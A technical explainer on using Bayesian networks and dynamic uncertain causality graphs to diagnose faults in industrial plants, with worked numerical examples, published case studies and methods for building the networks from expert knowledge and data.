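The European Union's AI Act does not require either kind of model for safety components of critical infrastructure. Its transparency rule, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Either a readable model or an opaque one with adequate explanations could meet that standard. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, says the high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among other services. The guide's summary of the list doesn't mention chemical plants. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain AI-based decisions that affect them, but that right excludes these infrastructure systems.

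None of the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure apply yet. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as their starting date. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Most of those standards are still missing, so companies have little guidance on how much transparency is enough.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, also narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its preamble, the term covers systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not those that solely assist users or optimise performance. A company that sells its diagnostic software purely as an aid to operators may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if a waterworks relies on the same software to prevent accidents.

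## How a Bayesian network finds a cause

Each variable in a Bayesian network is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first, the parent, directly influences the second. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has one list of probabilities, its priors, which describe how common each state is before anyone looks at the readings.

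In diagnostic networks the arrows usually run from faults to symptoms, because engineers know more about that direction. They can predict fairly confidently how a fouled jacket will affect a cooling valve, but an open valve could have several causes. Bayes' rule uses their knowledge of each fault's effects to calculate how probable the fault is, given the observed symptoms.

### The two-valve plant as a network

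Three nodes are enough for the plant with two cooling valves. The cause node has four states. Arrows run from it to one node for each valve, which records whether that valve has opened unusually wide. Suppose engineers have settled on these probabilities, from plant records or their own judgement:

| Cause | Prior | Reactor valve opens | Condenser valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
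| Warm supply | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fouled jacket | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Biased thermometer | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

There is no arrow between the valves. The network therefore assumes that, for a given cause, the position of one valve carries no further information about the other. The probability of any complete state of the plant is then a product with one entry from each table:

P(cause, reactor valve, condenser valve) = P(cause) × P(reactor valve | cause) × P(condenser valve | cause)

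where the bar means "given". Every Bayesian network factorises in this way, with each node depending only on its parents. Here the factorisation needs 11 numbers, against 15 for a list of every combination. For a four-state cause with 20 two-state symptoms, it needs 83 instead of about 4.2 million.

Tables in real networks look much the same. *Fault Diagnosis for Key Nuclear Power Plant Systems and Equipment* (2026) describes a network for a reactor's coolant system, including the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the coolant under pressure. One table entry gives a probability of 0.5223 that the pressuriser's pressure is low when its level is low.

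Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause after the readings have come in, which statisticians call its posterior:

P(cause | readings) = P(readings | cause) × P(cause) / P(readings)

In practice, the software multiplies along each row of the table, adds up the products and divides each one by the total. If both valves open, the calculation is:

| Cause | Multiplication | Product | Posterior |
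|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.00038 | 0.02 |
| Warm supply | 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.01620 | 0.91 |
| Fouled jacket | 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.00090 | 0.05 |
| Biased thermometer | 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.00040 | 0.02 |

An engineer can check each factor separately. The prior of 0.02 for warm supply means that the water is too warm about one time in fifty, which the engineer can check against the cooling tower's log. The 0.9 beside it means that the reactor valve visibly responds nine times in ten. The 0.05 in the fouling row means that deposits in the reactor jacket do not affect the condenser, which anyone who knows the pipework can judge.

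The multiplication also needs checking. In the top row, 0.02 × 0.02 is right only if the two valves of a healthy plant open independently. Suppose instead that half of these unexplained openings happen because the supply pumps lose pressure, which makes both controllers open their valves together. The chance of seeing both open without a listed fault is then about 0.01, or 25 times higher. The posterior for "no fault" rises from 2% to 35%, and the posterior for warm supply falls from 91% to 60%. An engineer who spots the problem can add low supply pressure as a fifth cause.

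If only the reactor valve opens, the last factor in each row becomes the probability that the condenser valve stays where it was:

| Cause | Multiplication | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.98 | 0.01862 | 0.41 |
| Warm supply | 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.00180 | 0.04 |
| Fouled jacket | 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.01710 | 0.38 |
| Biased thermometer | 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.95 | 0.00760 | 0.17 |

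Evidence from the condenser valve has almost ruled out warm supply as the cause, as it should. "No fault" is now the most likely single explanation, because healthy operation is so common that its rare false alarms add up, but the chance of a fault is still 59%.

Fouling ranks above a biased thermometer by a little over two to one, although the readings from these instruments do not distinguish the two faults. The ranking comes almost entirely from the priors, which make fouling twice as likely. It is therefore only as reliable as the plant's history, and it should be updated when that history changes. If a crew cleaned the jacket last week and the engineer cuts the fouling prior to 0.005, a biased thermometer becomes the more likely cause, at 23% against 13% for fouling.

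Some networks have no node for the fault. *An interpretable unsupervised Bayesian network model for fault detection and diagnosis* describes one that learns only from normal operation. A global index first signals that the plant has departed from normal. The method then uses two local indices to check each variable, on its own and in relation to others. The second check would help with the cooled reactor, where the temperature looks normal and only its relationship with the valve has changed. A labelling procedure then narrows the search and identifies the type of fault.

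### Missing readings and the next test

If the condenser valve's position indicator has failed, the software leaves that valve's factor out of the calculation, because the probabilities that the valve has and hasn't opened add up to one for each cause. With the reactor valve open and the condenser valve unknown, the posteriors are 30% for no fault, 29% each for warm supply and fouling, and 13% for the thermometer. A neural network with a fixed list of inputs usually needs someone to supply a substitute value. Leaving the factor out is only safe if the reading is missing for reasons unrelated to the fault. If warm water tends to damage the indicator, a missing reading is also evidence, and the Bayesian network needs a node for whether the reading is missing.

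An engineer can use the same arithmetic to choose what to check next. In the earlier case, where only the reactor valve has opened, an engineer who accepts the most probable answer, no fault, is right 41% of the time. Suppose the valve's record over recent months shows a slow climb in 90% of fouling cases and 5% of other cases. If there is a climb, the engineer names fouling. Fouling and a climb occur together with probability 0.38 × 0.9 = 0.34, so this contributes 0.34 to the chance of being right. If there is no climb, the engineer concludes that there is no fault, which adds 0.41 × 0.95 = 0.39. Checking the record raises the chance of a correct answer to 73%.

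A portable thermometer whose reading differs from the installed one's in 95% of bias cases and 2% of others raises the probability only to 56%. Measuring the supply temperature with the same reliability raises it to just 44%, because the condenser valve already provides that information. A plant would also weigh the cost of each check, and a missed fault may cost far more than a wasted inspection.

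Some published methods are simpler. *Dynamic Uncertain Causality Graph for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Zhang, 2012) proposes that the software prompt the user for an experiment or physical check when an arrow depends on a condition that nobody has observed. This identifies missing evidence but doesn't compare the value of different checks. *Optimization of a dynamic uncertain causality graph for fault diagnosis* (Di Maio and Zio, 2017) selects useful symptoms in advance. It started with a nuclear plant model of 23 faults and 262 symptoms and searched for the best subset of symptoms, which reduced the computing load without loss of accuracy.

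### Several faults at once

A single cause node cannot represent a fouled jacket and warm water on the same day, because its states exclude one another. The usual remedy is to give each fault its own yes-or-no node, with an arrow from each to the reactor valve. The valve's table then needs a row for every combination of faults, so the number of rows doubles with each fault added.

Engineers can avoid writing all those rows by assuming a "noisy-OR", in which each fault that is present can independently open the valve, and the valve does not open only if every cause fails to open it. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019) uses this model for diseases and symptoms. In the example plant, warm supply fails to open the valve with probability 0.1, fouling with 0.1, and unlisted causes with 0.98. When warm supply and fouling are both present, the valve opens with probability 1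 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.98, or about 99%.

Separate nodes also let one cause explain away another. The probability of fouling is 29% when only the reactor valve's opening is known. If someone then measures the supply water and finds it warm, the probability drops to 2.2%, barely above its prior, because the warm water already accounts for the valve's opening. This reasoning is correct, but it can leave a real second fault hidden. An operator who fixes the cooling tower has no particular reason to check the jacket until the valve fails to return to its normal opening.

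The noisy-OR assumption can also be wrong, because it lets faults reinforce one another but never cancel out. For example, a thermometer that reads low would close the cooling valve and fouling would open it, so if both faults occur together, the valve might not move.

### Time and feedback

The calculations so far use one set of readings. A dynamic Bayesian network accumulates evidence over time by repeating the nodes at each time step and adding arrows from one step to the next. Its tables include probabilities such as the chance that a clean jacket becomes fouled within an hour. Suppose that an hour later the reactor valve is still wide open, the condenser valve still has not moved, and the cause has not changed. Each product is then multiplied by the same two factors again, so "no fault" falls from 41% to 2% and fouling rises to 70%. But the second reading is new evidence only if any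 chance cause of the open valve would have passed within the hour. If a rise in production opened the valve and production is still high, the network has counted one observation twice.

Bu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *A platform for causal knowledge representation and inference in industrial fault diagnosis*, give reasons why plants seldom use these networks. Exact calculation can become very slow as the network grows, complex networks are hard to build, and training them takes fault data that a nuclear plant doesn't have. They also criticise the hidden Markov model, a simple dynamic network with one unobserved state per step, for depending only on the previous state. That objection seems too strong, because the probabilities for the previous state already reflect all the earlier readings. The model's limitation is that the state has to include whatever matters, such as how long the jacket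 has been fouling.

Feedback is a harder problem because a Bayesian network must be acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows may lead back to where it started. In the cooled reactor, however, temperature and the valve influence each other. The factorisation depends on there being no such cycles. Suppose the valve is wide open with probability 0.9 when the temperature is high and 0.1 when it is normal, while the temperature is high with probability 0.1 when the valve is wide open and 0.3 when it is not. Multiplying the two tables for each of the four combinations gives 0.09, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.63. These add up to 0.84 rather than 1, so they do not form a probability distribution.

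One solution is to unroll the loop in time, so that the temperature now affects the valve a minute later, which affects the temperature a minute after that. This matches the physics, but the time steps must be short enough to separate the two effects. The three-node network above is simpler. It leaves out the temperature and describes only where each valve settles once its controller has responded. This is adequate for a slow fault, but it cannot use the brief rise in temperature before the controller catches up.

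### A causality graph for a nuclear plant

The dynamic uncertain causality graph (DUCG) is Zhang's alternative for plants where faults are too rare to provide data. Bu and colleagues applied it to the secondary circuit of unit 1 at the Ningde nuclear power plant in China, which drives the turbine with steam and returns the condensed water. Experts drew a small graph for each fault, and the software joined them into one graph with 24 root faults, 141 signals and 1,192 arrows. Each arrow gives the probability that the parent's state produces the child's. For example, when one condensate pump shuts down, the neighbouring pump's outlet pressure drops with probability 0.9.

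Nobody could follow a diagnosis through 1,192 arrows, so the software prunes the graph to fit the evidence. It first splits the graph again into one part per root fault. It then uses Zhang's rules to delete arrows that cannot matter. For example, it deletes an arrow if the parent could not have produced the state that the instruments show, or if the supposed effect appeared before its cause. It also deletes unobserved variables that lead to no other variable. Finally, it joins what remains to the graph from the previous moment, so the operator can see the fault spreading.

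Next, the software discards any fault that cannot explain every abnormal signal, because Bu and colleagues assume that only one root fault occurs at a time. For each remaining fault, it traces the signals back to that fault and multiplies the probabilities along the way, then ranks the results. It repeats these steps whenever a new abnormal signal arrives.

*An Industrial Fault Diagnostic System* (2022), the journal version of this work, goes through a small example with three root faults, numbered 1, 2 and 8. Fault 2 has two forms, called a and b here. At first, reading 5 is abnormal while readings 3 and 6 are normal. Fault 8 cannot affect reading 5, so the software removes it before calculating anything. The others develop as follows:

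| Evidence | Fault 1 | Fault 2a | Fault 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 5 abnormal, 3 and 6 normal | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006 (13%) | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 (54%) | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015 (33%) |
| Reading 6 becomes abnormal | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004 (2%) | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 (15%) | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135 (82%) |
| Readings 4 and 7 become abnormal | removed | 0.025 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.00525 (6%) | 0.135 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.0756 (94%) |

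The first number in each of the top two rows is the fault's prior, and the rest are the probabilities of the readings. Fault 2b overtakes 2a because it disturbs reading 6 nine times in ten, while 2a does so only half the time. Fault 1 disappears in the last row because no arrow leads from it to reading 7. Reading 4 doesn't affect the ranking because it depends on reading 5 in the same way under either form of fault 2, and so contributes 0.7 to both products.

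Bu and colleagues also demonstrate the method on a simulated failure of a condensate extraction pump. One second after the fault began, the only signal was low pressure at a heater's intake, which 16 of the 24 faults could have caused. The software ranked a failed vacuum pump first, at 61.07%, and the actual fault second, at 35.87%. Two seconds later, another signal arrived that a failed vacuum pump could not have caused. The faulty pump moved to first place with 54.02%, ahead of a neighbouring pump with 45.98%. After one more second, it was the only candidate left. The early ranking was wrong, but its probabilities reflected the uncertainty, and the operator could see which signal had changed it.

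The software diagnosed all 24 test cases correctly, 17 of them from the first abnormal signal, and averaged less than 400 milliseconds per update. When a turbine valve closed, it ranked that fault first immediately but needed twelve rounds of evidence to confirm it. These results are good, but the test was easy because every case came from the plant's simulator, began at full power and involved a single fault that was already in the graph. One fault appears in two forms, so the 24 cases cover 23 of the faults. They leave out a leak in one of the feedwater pipes. Even if the cases were a random sample of real faults, 24 successes out of 24 would be compatible with an error rate of about 12%. *An Industrial Fault Diagnostic System* acknowledges that testing on one simulated application is incomplete, and recommends that several experts build each model and a third party audit it.

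### How the graph differs from an ordinary network

In the small example, an ordinary Bayesian network with one cause node and the same numbers would produce the same percentages, because the arithmetic is Bayes' rule. The methods differ mainly in how they treat a fault that doesn't explain a signal. In the two-valve network, every cause has some small chance of producing every reading, so a reading that fits a cause poorly lowers its rank without eliminating it, whereas the Ningde software deletes the fault. If an unrelated sensor breaks during a pump failure and sends a false alarm, the software removes the correct diagnosis from the list because no arrow connects the pump to that signal. Two real faults at once could leave the list empty. In Zhang's original design, the software instead adds an "unknown cause" when pruning leaves an observed signal with no possible cause, which also shows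 engineers that something is missing from the graph.

DUCG also needs fewer numbers. In Zhang's example, a variable has five states and five parents with five states each. An ordinary table needs 5⁶ = 15,625 entries. DUCG gives each parent its own table of 25 entries and a weight, for a total of 130 numbers. Engineers can leave out entries that don't concern them, such as the causes of a normal reading.

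The noisy-OR needs similarly few parameters, but Zhang argues that it fails when different causes push a variable to different states. In a refrigerator, a coolant leak might make the temperature high with probability 0.6, while a failed sensor might make it low with probability 0.8. If both happen, these probabilities add up to 1.4. DUCG instead takes a weighted average of the probabilities from each cause. With equal weights, the temperature is high with probability 0.3, low with 0.4 and normal with 0.3.

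Averaging has its own drawback, as Zhang's example of a burglar alarm shows. An intruder, a rat, an earthquake or an unknown cause can set off the alarm. When it sounds and there has been no earthquake, pruning removes the earthquake branch, and the method gives the intruder a probability of 75%, the rat 23% and an unknown cause 18%. These add up to more than 100% because this version of DUCG allows causes to coincide. But the intruder and the rat share the weight equally even when there is no rat. By the engineer's figures, an intruder alone triggers the alarm about 74% of the time, whereas the calculation uses roughly 20%. If averaging did not reduce these figures, the probability of the unknown cause would be nearer 6% than 18%.

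Bu and colleagues avoid this dilution because they split the graph by fault, which leaves each reading in their example with a single active parent. This requires them to assume that only one fault occurs at a time. They also describe the averaging form of DUCG as "somehow exceeding probability theory", which is a reason not to read its percentages as ordinary probabilities.

The evidence that DUCG can handle feedback is weaker than the claims. Zhang's 2012 paper covers only acyclic graphs. Bu and colleagues state that the later version allows loops. The parameters of their worked example include an arrow from reading 4 back to itself, but the calculation leaves it out. *Temporal Constrained Dynamic Uncertain Causality Graph for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), by other researchers, extends DUCG's handling of time. It adds time limits to the spread of a fault, to diagnose faults that come and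 go, and demonstrates this on an illustrative example.

### Whether the likeliest fault caused the symptoms

A posterior measures how likely a fault is to be present, but a root cause must also have caused the symptoms. Richens and colleagues give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema has a high posterior because it is common among elderly smokers, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, so a doctor would sensibly consider angina instead.

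The same can happen to the cooled reactor. Suppose the jacket is due for cleaning, so that it has thin deposits with probability 0.7, but such deposits open the valve noticeably only 5% of the time. It is also summer, and the supply is too warm with probability 0.1, which opens the valve 90% of the time. Unlisted causes open it 2% of the time, and the thermometer is sound. When the valve opens, a noisy-OR network gives these results:

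| Fault | Probability that it is present | Probability that removing it would have kept the valve in place |
|---|---|---|
| Thin deposits | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Warm supply | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The deposits rank first by posterior probability, so a crew following the ranking would shut down the reactor to clean its jacket. The deposits are probably there, but removing them would probably have changed nothing.

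The last column depends on two incompatible states of the same valve, open in fact and closed in the hypothetical case, so conditioning on evidence cannot produce it. Richens and colleagues calculate it with a twin network, in which one copy of the network represents the plant as observed and the other represents the plant with one fault removed. Both copies share chance events, such as whether these deposits were thick enough to move the valve today. The software enters the readings in the first copy, switches the fault off in the second and calculates which symptoms remain there.

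For a fault with several symptoms, the sum of these probabilities is the "expected disablement", the number of present symptoms that curing the fault would be expected to remove. A second measure, "expected sufficiency", is the number of symptoms expected to persist if every other cause were gone. For the open valve, the expected sufficiency is 0.25 for the deposits and 0.65 for warm supply. These values are slightly higher than the expected disablement because expected sufficiency counts the open valve towards both faults when either alone would have opened it.

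Richens and colleagues tested counterfactual ranking on 1,671 written medical cases, using one disease network and changing only how they ranked its answers. When the software returned lists as long as those of 44 doctors, ranking by posterior included the true disease in 72.52% of cases, and ranking by expected sufficiency, the counterfactual measure, included it in 77.26%. The doctors averaged 71.40%. For the top answer alone, the counterfactual ranking gained only 2.5 percentage points over the posterior. The posterior was mostly good enough for identifying the best candidate, and the counterfactual ranking helped more with ordering the candidates below it. In a plant, a crew inspects those lower-ranked faults when the first guess is wrong.

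Richens and colleagues say that existing Bayesian diagnostic networks outside medicine could use the method without changes to the model, but they tested it only on medical cases. It would do little for a network with a single cause node, where the presence of one fault rules out the others, so a fault that is present is nearly always responsible. The method should help most in plants where minor faults are common and often coincide, which probably includes most old plants. It also depends on the arrows pointing the right way. If one is reversed, the network will still calculate an effect of removing a fault, but the result will be wrong.

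In *Bayesian Learning of Causal Networks for Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis*, Castelletti, Niro and colleagues (2024) treat a fault as an outside intervention on a network of measurements. They used nearly five years of data from 48 sensors in a working power plant that generates electricity from low-temperature heat. Engineers had marked a period of poor performance, from August 2019 to April 2021, when they suspected a fluid leak. For each variable, the method estimates the probability that the fault affected it directly rather than through other variables. The researchers withheld the type of fault from the software, and engineers later used that information to judge the results. The software can narrow the search to a few measured variables, but an engineer still has to infer the leak because no sensor measures it directly.

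## Where the network's expert knowledge comes from

To build the network for the two cooling valves, someone has to list the possible causes, decide which readings each one affects, and assign a number to each effect. With four causes and two valves, an engineer could do this in an afternoon. A large plant has far more of both. Serious faults are rare, so the plant's records supply few of the numbers, and most have to come from people.

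Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes building a network in the 1980s with a plant pathologist who advised apple growers on damaged roots. Henrion started with the root disorders and asked what could affect each one, what it could cause and what evidence the pathologist would look for. Drawing the first version of the network, with about 30 nodes, took roughly a day. The pathologist generally expressed each probability first as a phrase, such as "unlikely" or "a toss-up", and then as a rough number.

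Discussing the numbers exposed mistakes in the drawing. The pathologist had drawn one arrow from recorded cold spells to cold damage in the orchard and another to reports of cold damage in the region, then realised that the damage and the reports were related in a way these arrows didn't capture. The missing node was cold damage in the region itself, which nobody had observed directly. Henrion treats this kind of unexplained dependence as a useful sign of a hidden variable. Low supply pressure is a similar variable, because it can open both cooling valves at once.

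*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes how much work this took in a 1990s project on choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. Two oncologists met the researchers for two hours every two or three weeks for about two years, or 70 to 100 hours in all, to settle a graph of more than 70 nodes. The graph needed almost 3,000 probabilities. Patient records were too few and the medical literature contained hardly anything usable, so the same two doctors had to supply the numbers.

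The standard ways of asking for probabilities, such as having the doctors compare lotteries or imagine a hundred similar patients, were too slow. The researchers instead wrote out each probability as a question in plain words, beside a scale marked with words and numbers, and collected 150 to 200 an hour. At that rate all 3,000 would take 15 to 20 hours, so the arrows took the doctors several times as long as the probabilities. The researchers spent about ten hours preparing for each interview. They regarded the answers as first estimates. For example, the doctors took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, although the scale put it near 15%.

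Experts also misunderstand the questions. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) notes that most experts, when asked how likely a non-smoker is to have throat cancer, give the figure for people in general. Similarly, an engineer asked how often a cooling valve opens wide when the jacket is clean could answer with how often it opens wide overall. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (2013) finds that experts are uncomfortable giving exact numbers but readily make rougher statements, such as that one outcome is more likely than another. It proposes a method for turning these statements into limits on the probabilities.

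### From 1,024 numbers to 11

Suppose ten faults, each present or absent, can open a cooling valve. They can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the valve's table needs a probability for each. Even at the oncologists' pace, answering the questions for this one valve would take five to seven hours, and most of them would be about combinations nobody has seen.

The noisy-OR assumption, that each fault can open the valve independently of the others, cuts this to 11 numbers, or about four minutes of questions. Ten of them are strengths, one for each fault, and the last is a "leak", which *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) defines as the probability of the symptom when every listed cause is absent. The rest of the table follows from

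P(valve opens) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − strength of fault 1) × (1 − strength of fault 2) × …

with one factor for each fault that is present.

Engineers need to be questioned carefully about the strengths, because their estimates may already include the leak. If the leak is 10% and engineers say that the valve opens in 20% of cases when any one fault occurs alone, that 20% includes the background openings. Henrion's correction reduces each strength to about 11%. With three such faults present, the valve then opens with probability 37%, compared with 54% if an engineer enters 20% as each strength.

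Noisy-OR cannot represent faults that cancel out, or faults that matter only in combination. In the cooled reactor, supply water that is two degrees too warm raises the cooling flow from 10 to 11.1 kilograms per second, and so does fouling with the same effect as two degrees of warming. If the network counts the valve as wide open above 12 kilograms per second, neither fault is enough alone, and an engineer would correctly give both a strength of zero. Together they raise the flow to 12.5, so the valve is certain to open wide, but the formula gives only the leak probability. A main pump and its backup cause the same difficulty, because losing just one of them has no visible effect.

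Henrion compared noisy-OR tables with ones the pathologist had filled in directly. For one symptom, noisy-OR needed 5 numbers instead of 18, and its largest error was 0.15. In three practical networks, Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2006) found that noisy-MAX, a version for variables with more than two states, closely fitted up to half of the tables, which is a large saving but leaves the rest without a close fit. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, which draws on defence work, goes further and says that the causes in its networks seldom act independently.

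The saving also grows with the number of states. By the formula in Li, Poupart and van Beek (2011), a noisy-MAX model needs 160 numbers for a five-state node with ten five-state causes, not counting any leak. The full table would need about 39 million.

Most of the numbers can be rough, but some need to be accurate. Henrion shows that errors shrink as they pass along a chain from cause to effect, but reasoning back from conflicting evidence can magnify them. In the apple network, the weather made cold damage in the region 95% likely, yet nobody had reported any. The pathologist estimated a 2.5% chance that real damage would go unreported, which lowered the probability of damage to 33%. An estimate of 10% would have lowered it only to 67%. Interviewers should therefore spend their time on the small probabilities that could overturn a diagnosis.

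### Converting documents that engineers already have

Many plants already have fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as an overheated reactor, and works down through AND and OR gates to basic failures. To convert one into a network, engineers turn each basic failure into a node without parents and each gate into a table of zeros and ones. This gives them the arrows and most of the tables, but they still have to find the failure rates.

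Soleimani, Shahbeigi and Nasr Esfahani (2024), in *A Bayesian network development methodology for fault analysis*, point out that a fault tree generally allows each part only two states, and that its gates cannot express most of the ways in which the parts of a complex system interact. To model the system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, they started instead from a confidential design document that showed how its control signals flow. They began with 13 variables, merged those that described the same quantity and removed two that only passed signals along. This left seven critical parameters, which experts had already identified. They added a dummy node to break a loop, and used a fault tree only to check the result.

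They also checked the arrows against correlations in operating data. This check is good for finding duplicate variables, such as the measured and simulated outlet levels (correlation 0.94), but it can't reliably confirm causes in a controlled plant, because feedback can weaken or even reverse a correlation.

Failure-mode tables are another common source. An engineer fills in a row for each way a part can fail, lists its causes and effects, and scores from 1 to 10 how severe the effects are and how often the causes occur. *An ontology-driven Bayesian network approach to fault diagnosis and correction in manufacturing* (Wilhelm, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that converts such tables into a Bayesian network automatically, for a line that assembles pneumatic valves at the German company Festo. An ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of things and relations, defines what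 counts as a cause, a failure mode, an effect or a repair. A dictionary merges different names for the same fault. The software then draws arrows from causes to failure modes and from failure modes to effects, and adds nodes for the repairs and for the location in the line.

The scores provide most of the probabilities. A cause's frequency score becomes its prior. If the cause leads to a single failure mode, the software gives that mode a probability of 98%, and assigns 1.9% to an "unknown" state and 0.1% to normal operation. The software took about an eighth of a second to build the structure and fill in the numbers. Before that, people had to complete missing entries, add faults from their own experience, work out repairs that the tables left out, and estimate the probabilities that the scores didn't cover.

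The network gave the answer two company experts expected in all 25 test cases. The score therefore measures agreement with experts, and field tests are still to come. Some of the margins were narrow. In one case, the network gave the expected failure mode 52% and a competing one 46%.

The percentages also need care because, when a cause can lead to several failure modes, the software divides the probability among them in proportion to severity multiplied by frequency. If two modes are equally common but one is twice as severe, the more severe one gets twice the probability. This may be sensible for deciding what to inspect first, but the percentages don't estimate how likely each mode is to have occurred. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers may not match real fault frequencies, and recommend them as starting values.

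### Describing how the plant should work

A table of failures contains only those that someone foresaw, and Barbini, Bratosin and van Gerwen (2020), in *Model based diagnosis in complex industrial systems*, point out that designers miss a considerable number of the faults in a complex machine. They ask engineers to describe normal behaviour instead. For each type of component, an engineer writes down its inputs, its outputs and how they should be related, then connects the components according to the design. Software turns the description into a Bayesian network and gives each component a "health" node, which is either normal or abnormal.

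One small example has a power supply and two heaters. The supply is switched on, but both heaters are cold. Without needing a list of the ways a heater can break, the software finds two minimal explanations: either the power supply has failed or both heaters have.

This saves the most work when a machine contains many copies of the same part. Barbini and colleagues applied the method to a heating system with 16 power supplies, 70 heaters and 24 thermocouples, where one heater description covers all 70. Engineers still had to choose the thresholds that turn sensor readings into states. They also had to rule out impossible behaviour, such as a broken power supply that delivers power when switched off, because the software otherwise treats every departure from normal as a possible fault. And they simplified the control loops to on/off switches, which would remove the gradual compensation that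 matters in the cooled reactor.

The method doesn't provide realistic priors. Barbini and colleagues start every component at a 50% chance of being abnormal, which gives the power supply in the small example an 80% chance of being abnormal. If each part were faulty only 1% of the time, that result would be 99%. The list of possible explanations is sound in both cases, but the percentages are not very informative until someone adds failure rates.

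### Learning the arrows from records

Software can also search plant records for the graph that fits them best, but several graphs may fit equally well. For example, if deposits open a valve and the open valve raises the flow, deposits and flow are correlated overall but independent at any given valve position. A graph with both arrows reversed implies the same pattern, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish the two. Only some patterns show which way the arrows point, such as the one produced when two unrelated causes share an effect.

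*Fusion-Learning of Bayesian Network Models for Fault Diagnostics* (Ademujimi and Prabhu, 2021) compares graphs learned by a standard search algorithm with graphs that came from experts and repair logs, treating the latter as correct. The graphs describe about 300 backup power units that keep an organisation's computer network running. For the six most frequent alarm messages, the correct graph had two arrows, and the learned graph had five errors. For the high-temperature alarm, the learned graph had nine errors, and most of its arrows pointed the wrong way.

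The logs were a much richer source. Technicians had written down what they found in 733 incidents, sometimes including a chain of causes, such as a transformer fire that led to a power cut. An expert marked the symptoms, causes and links in 421 of these entries, and software used the resulting vocabulary to process the rest. At about 20 minutes an entry, the expert's part would take 140 hours, compared with 244 hours for marking all 733. Much of the benefit came from merging different wordings. In a sample of 62 tags, "high_temperature_alarm" appeared only 4 times, but 40 tags had that meaning, so merging them raised the alarm's estimated probability from 6.5% to 64.5%.

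The logs gave 38 variables and 41 arrows, and the sensor messages added two more. The sensor messages alone would have given six variables and two arrows. Ademujimi and Prabhu warn that logs can be wrong, and that some technicians deliberately record false diagnoses because they fear being replaced.

Researchers can also combine expert knowledge and data to draw the graph. Wang, Liu and Lu (2024), in *Ensemble Bayesian Network for root cause analysis of product defects*, used records of 6,791 production jobs at a maker of plastic drug packaging. They built one network from expert knowledge alone and used seven algorithms to learn others, with and without arrows that analysts and operators had suggested. Their error score gives equal weight to mistakes in the causes' probabilities and in their ranking.

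| Source of the arrows | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0.038 | 0.105 |
| Data and experts | 0.018 | 0.078 |
| Experts only | 0.080 | – |

All seven algorithms did better with the experts' arrows. The experts' own network did worse than the best learned networks, although it beat four of the seven algorithms when they used data alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that people miss relationships that only appear in detailed data. Industry experts had helped decide the true cause of each defect, so knowing the causes of individual defects evidently didn't guarantee a good network. A factory that records thousands of jobs, many with defects, is also unusually well suited to learning from data.

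Language models can now draft much of this material. *From Documents to Database* (2025) demonstrates a tool that writes failure-mode tables from reference documents. In *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), a panel of language-model agents estimates every probability, while the user still defines the nodes, states and arrows. Drawing the arrows is harder to delegate. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), a language model working without data reproduced a small textbook network exactly but averaged about 42 errors on Alarm, a much larger network for monitoring patients. Current models may well do better. The small network is so widely published that a model could have learned it from its training text, which would not help with an unfamiliar plant.

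### What a missing cause does

Every one of these methods can leave out a cause. To see the effect, delete warm supply water from the two-valve network and raise the prior for "no fault" from 0.95 to 0.97, so that the priors still add up to one. Then let the supply warm up, so that both valves open:

| Cause | Multiplication | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.97 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.00039 | 0.23 |
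| Fouled jacket | 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.00090 | 0.53 |
| Biased thermometer | 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.00040 | 0.24 |

The complete network gave warm supply a probability of 91% on the same evidence. The reduced one gives the fouled jacket 53%, and sensible checks increase the error. If a portable thermometer agrees with the installed one, the probability of fouling rises to 69%. If both valves are still open an hour later and the network counts this as new evidence, it reaches 98%. A crew would then shut down the reactor to clean a jacket that has no fault.

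The total of the products, which is the probability of the evidence, gives some warning because it falls from 0.018 in the complete network to 0.0017 in the reduced one. A single low value proves little, because rare events happen and any exact combination of fifty readings is improbable. Repeated occurrences are stronger evidence. Over 100 separate days, the reduced network predicts both valves open on 0.17 days on average, with about a 1% chance of two or more such days. If warm supply is as common as the complete network assumes, both valves would be open on about two days.

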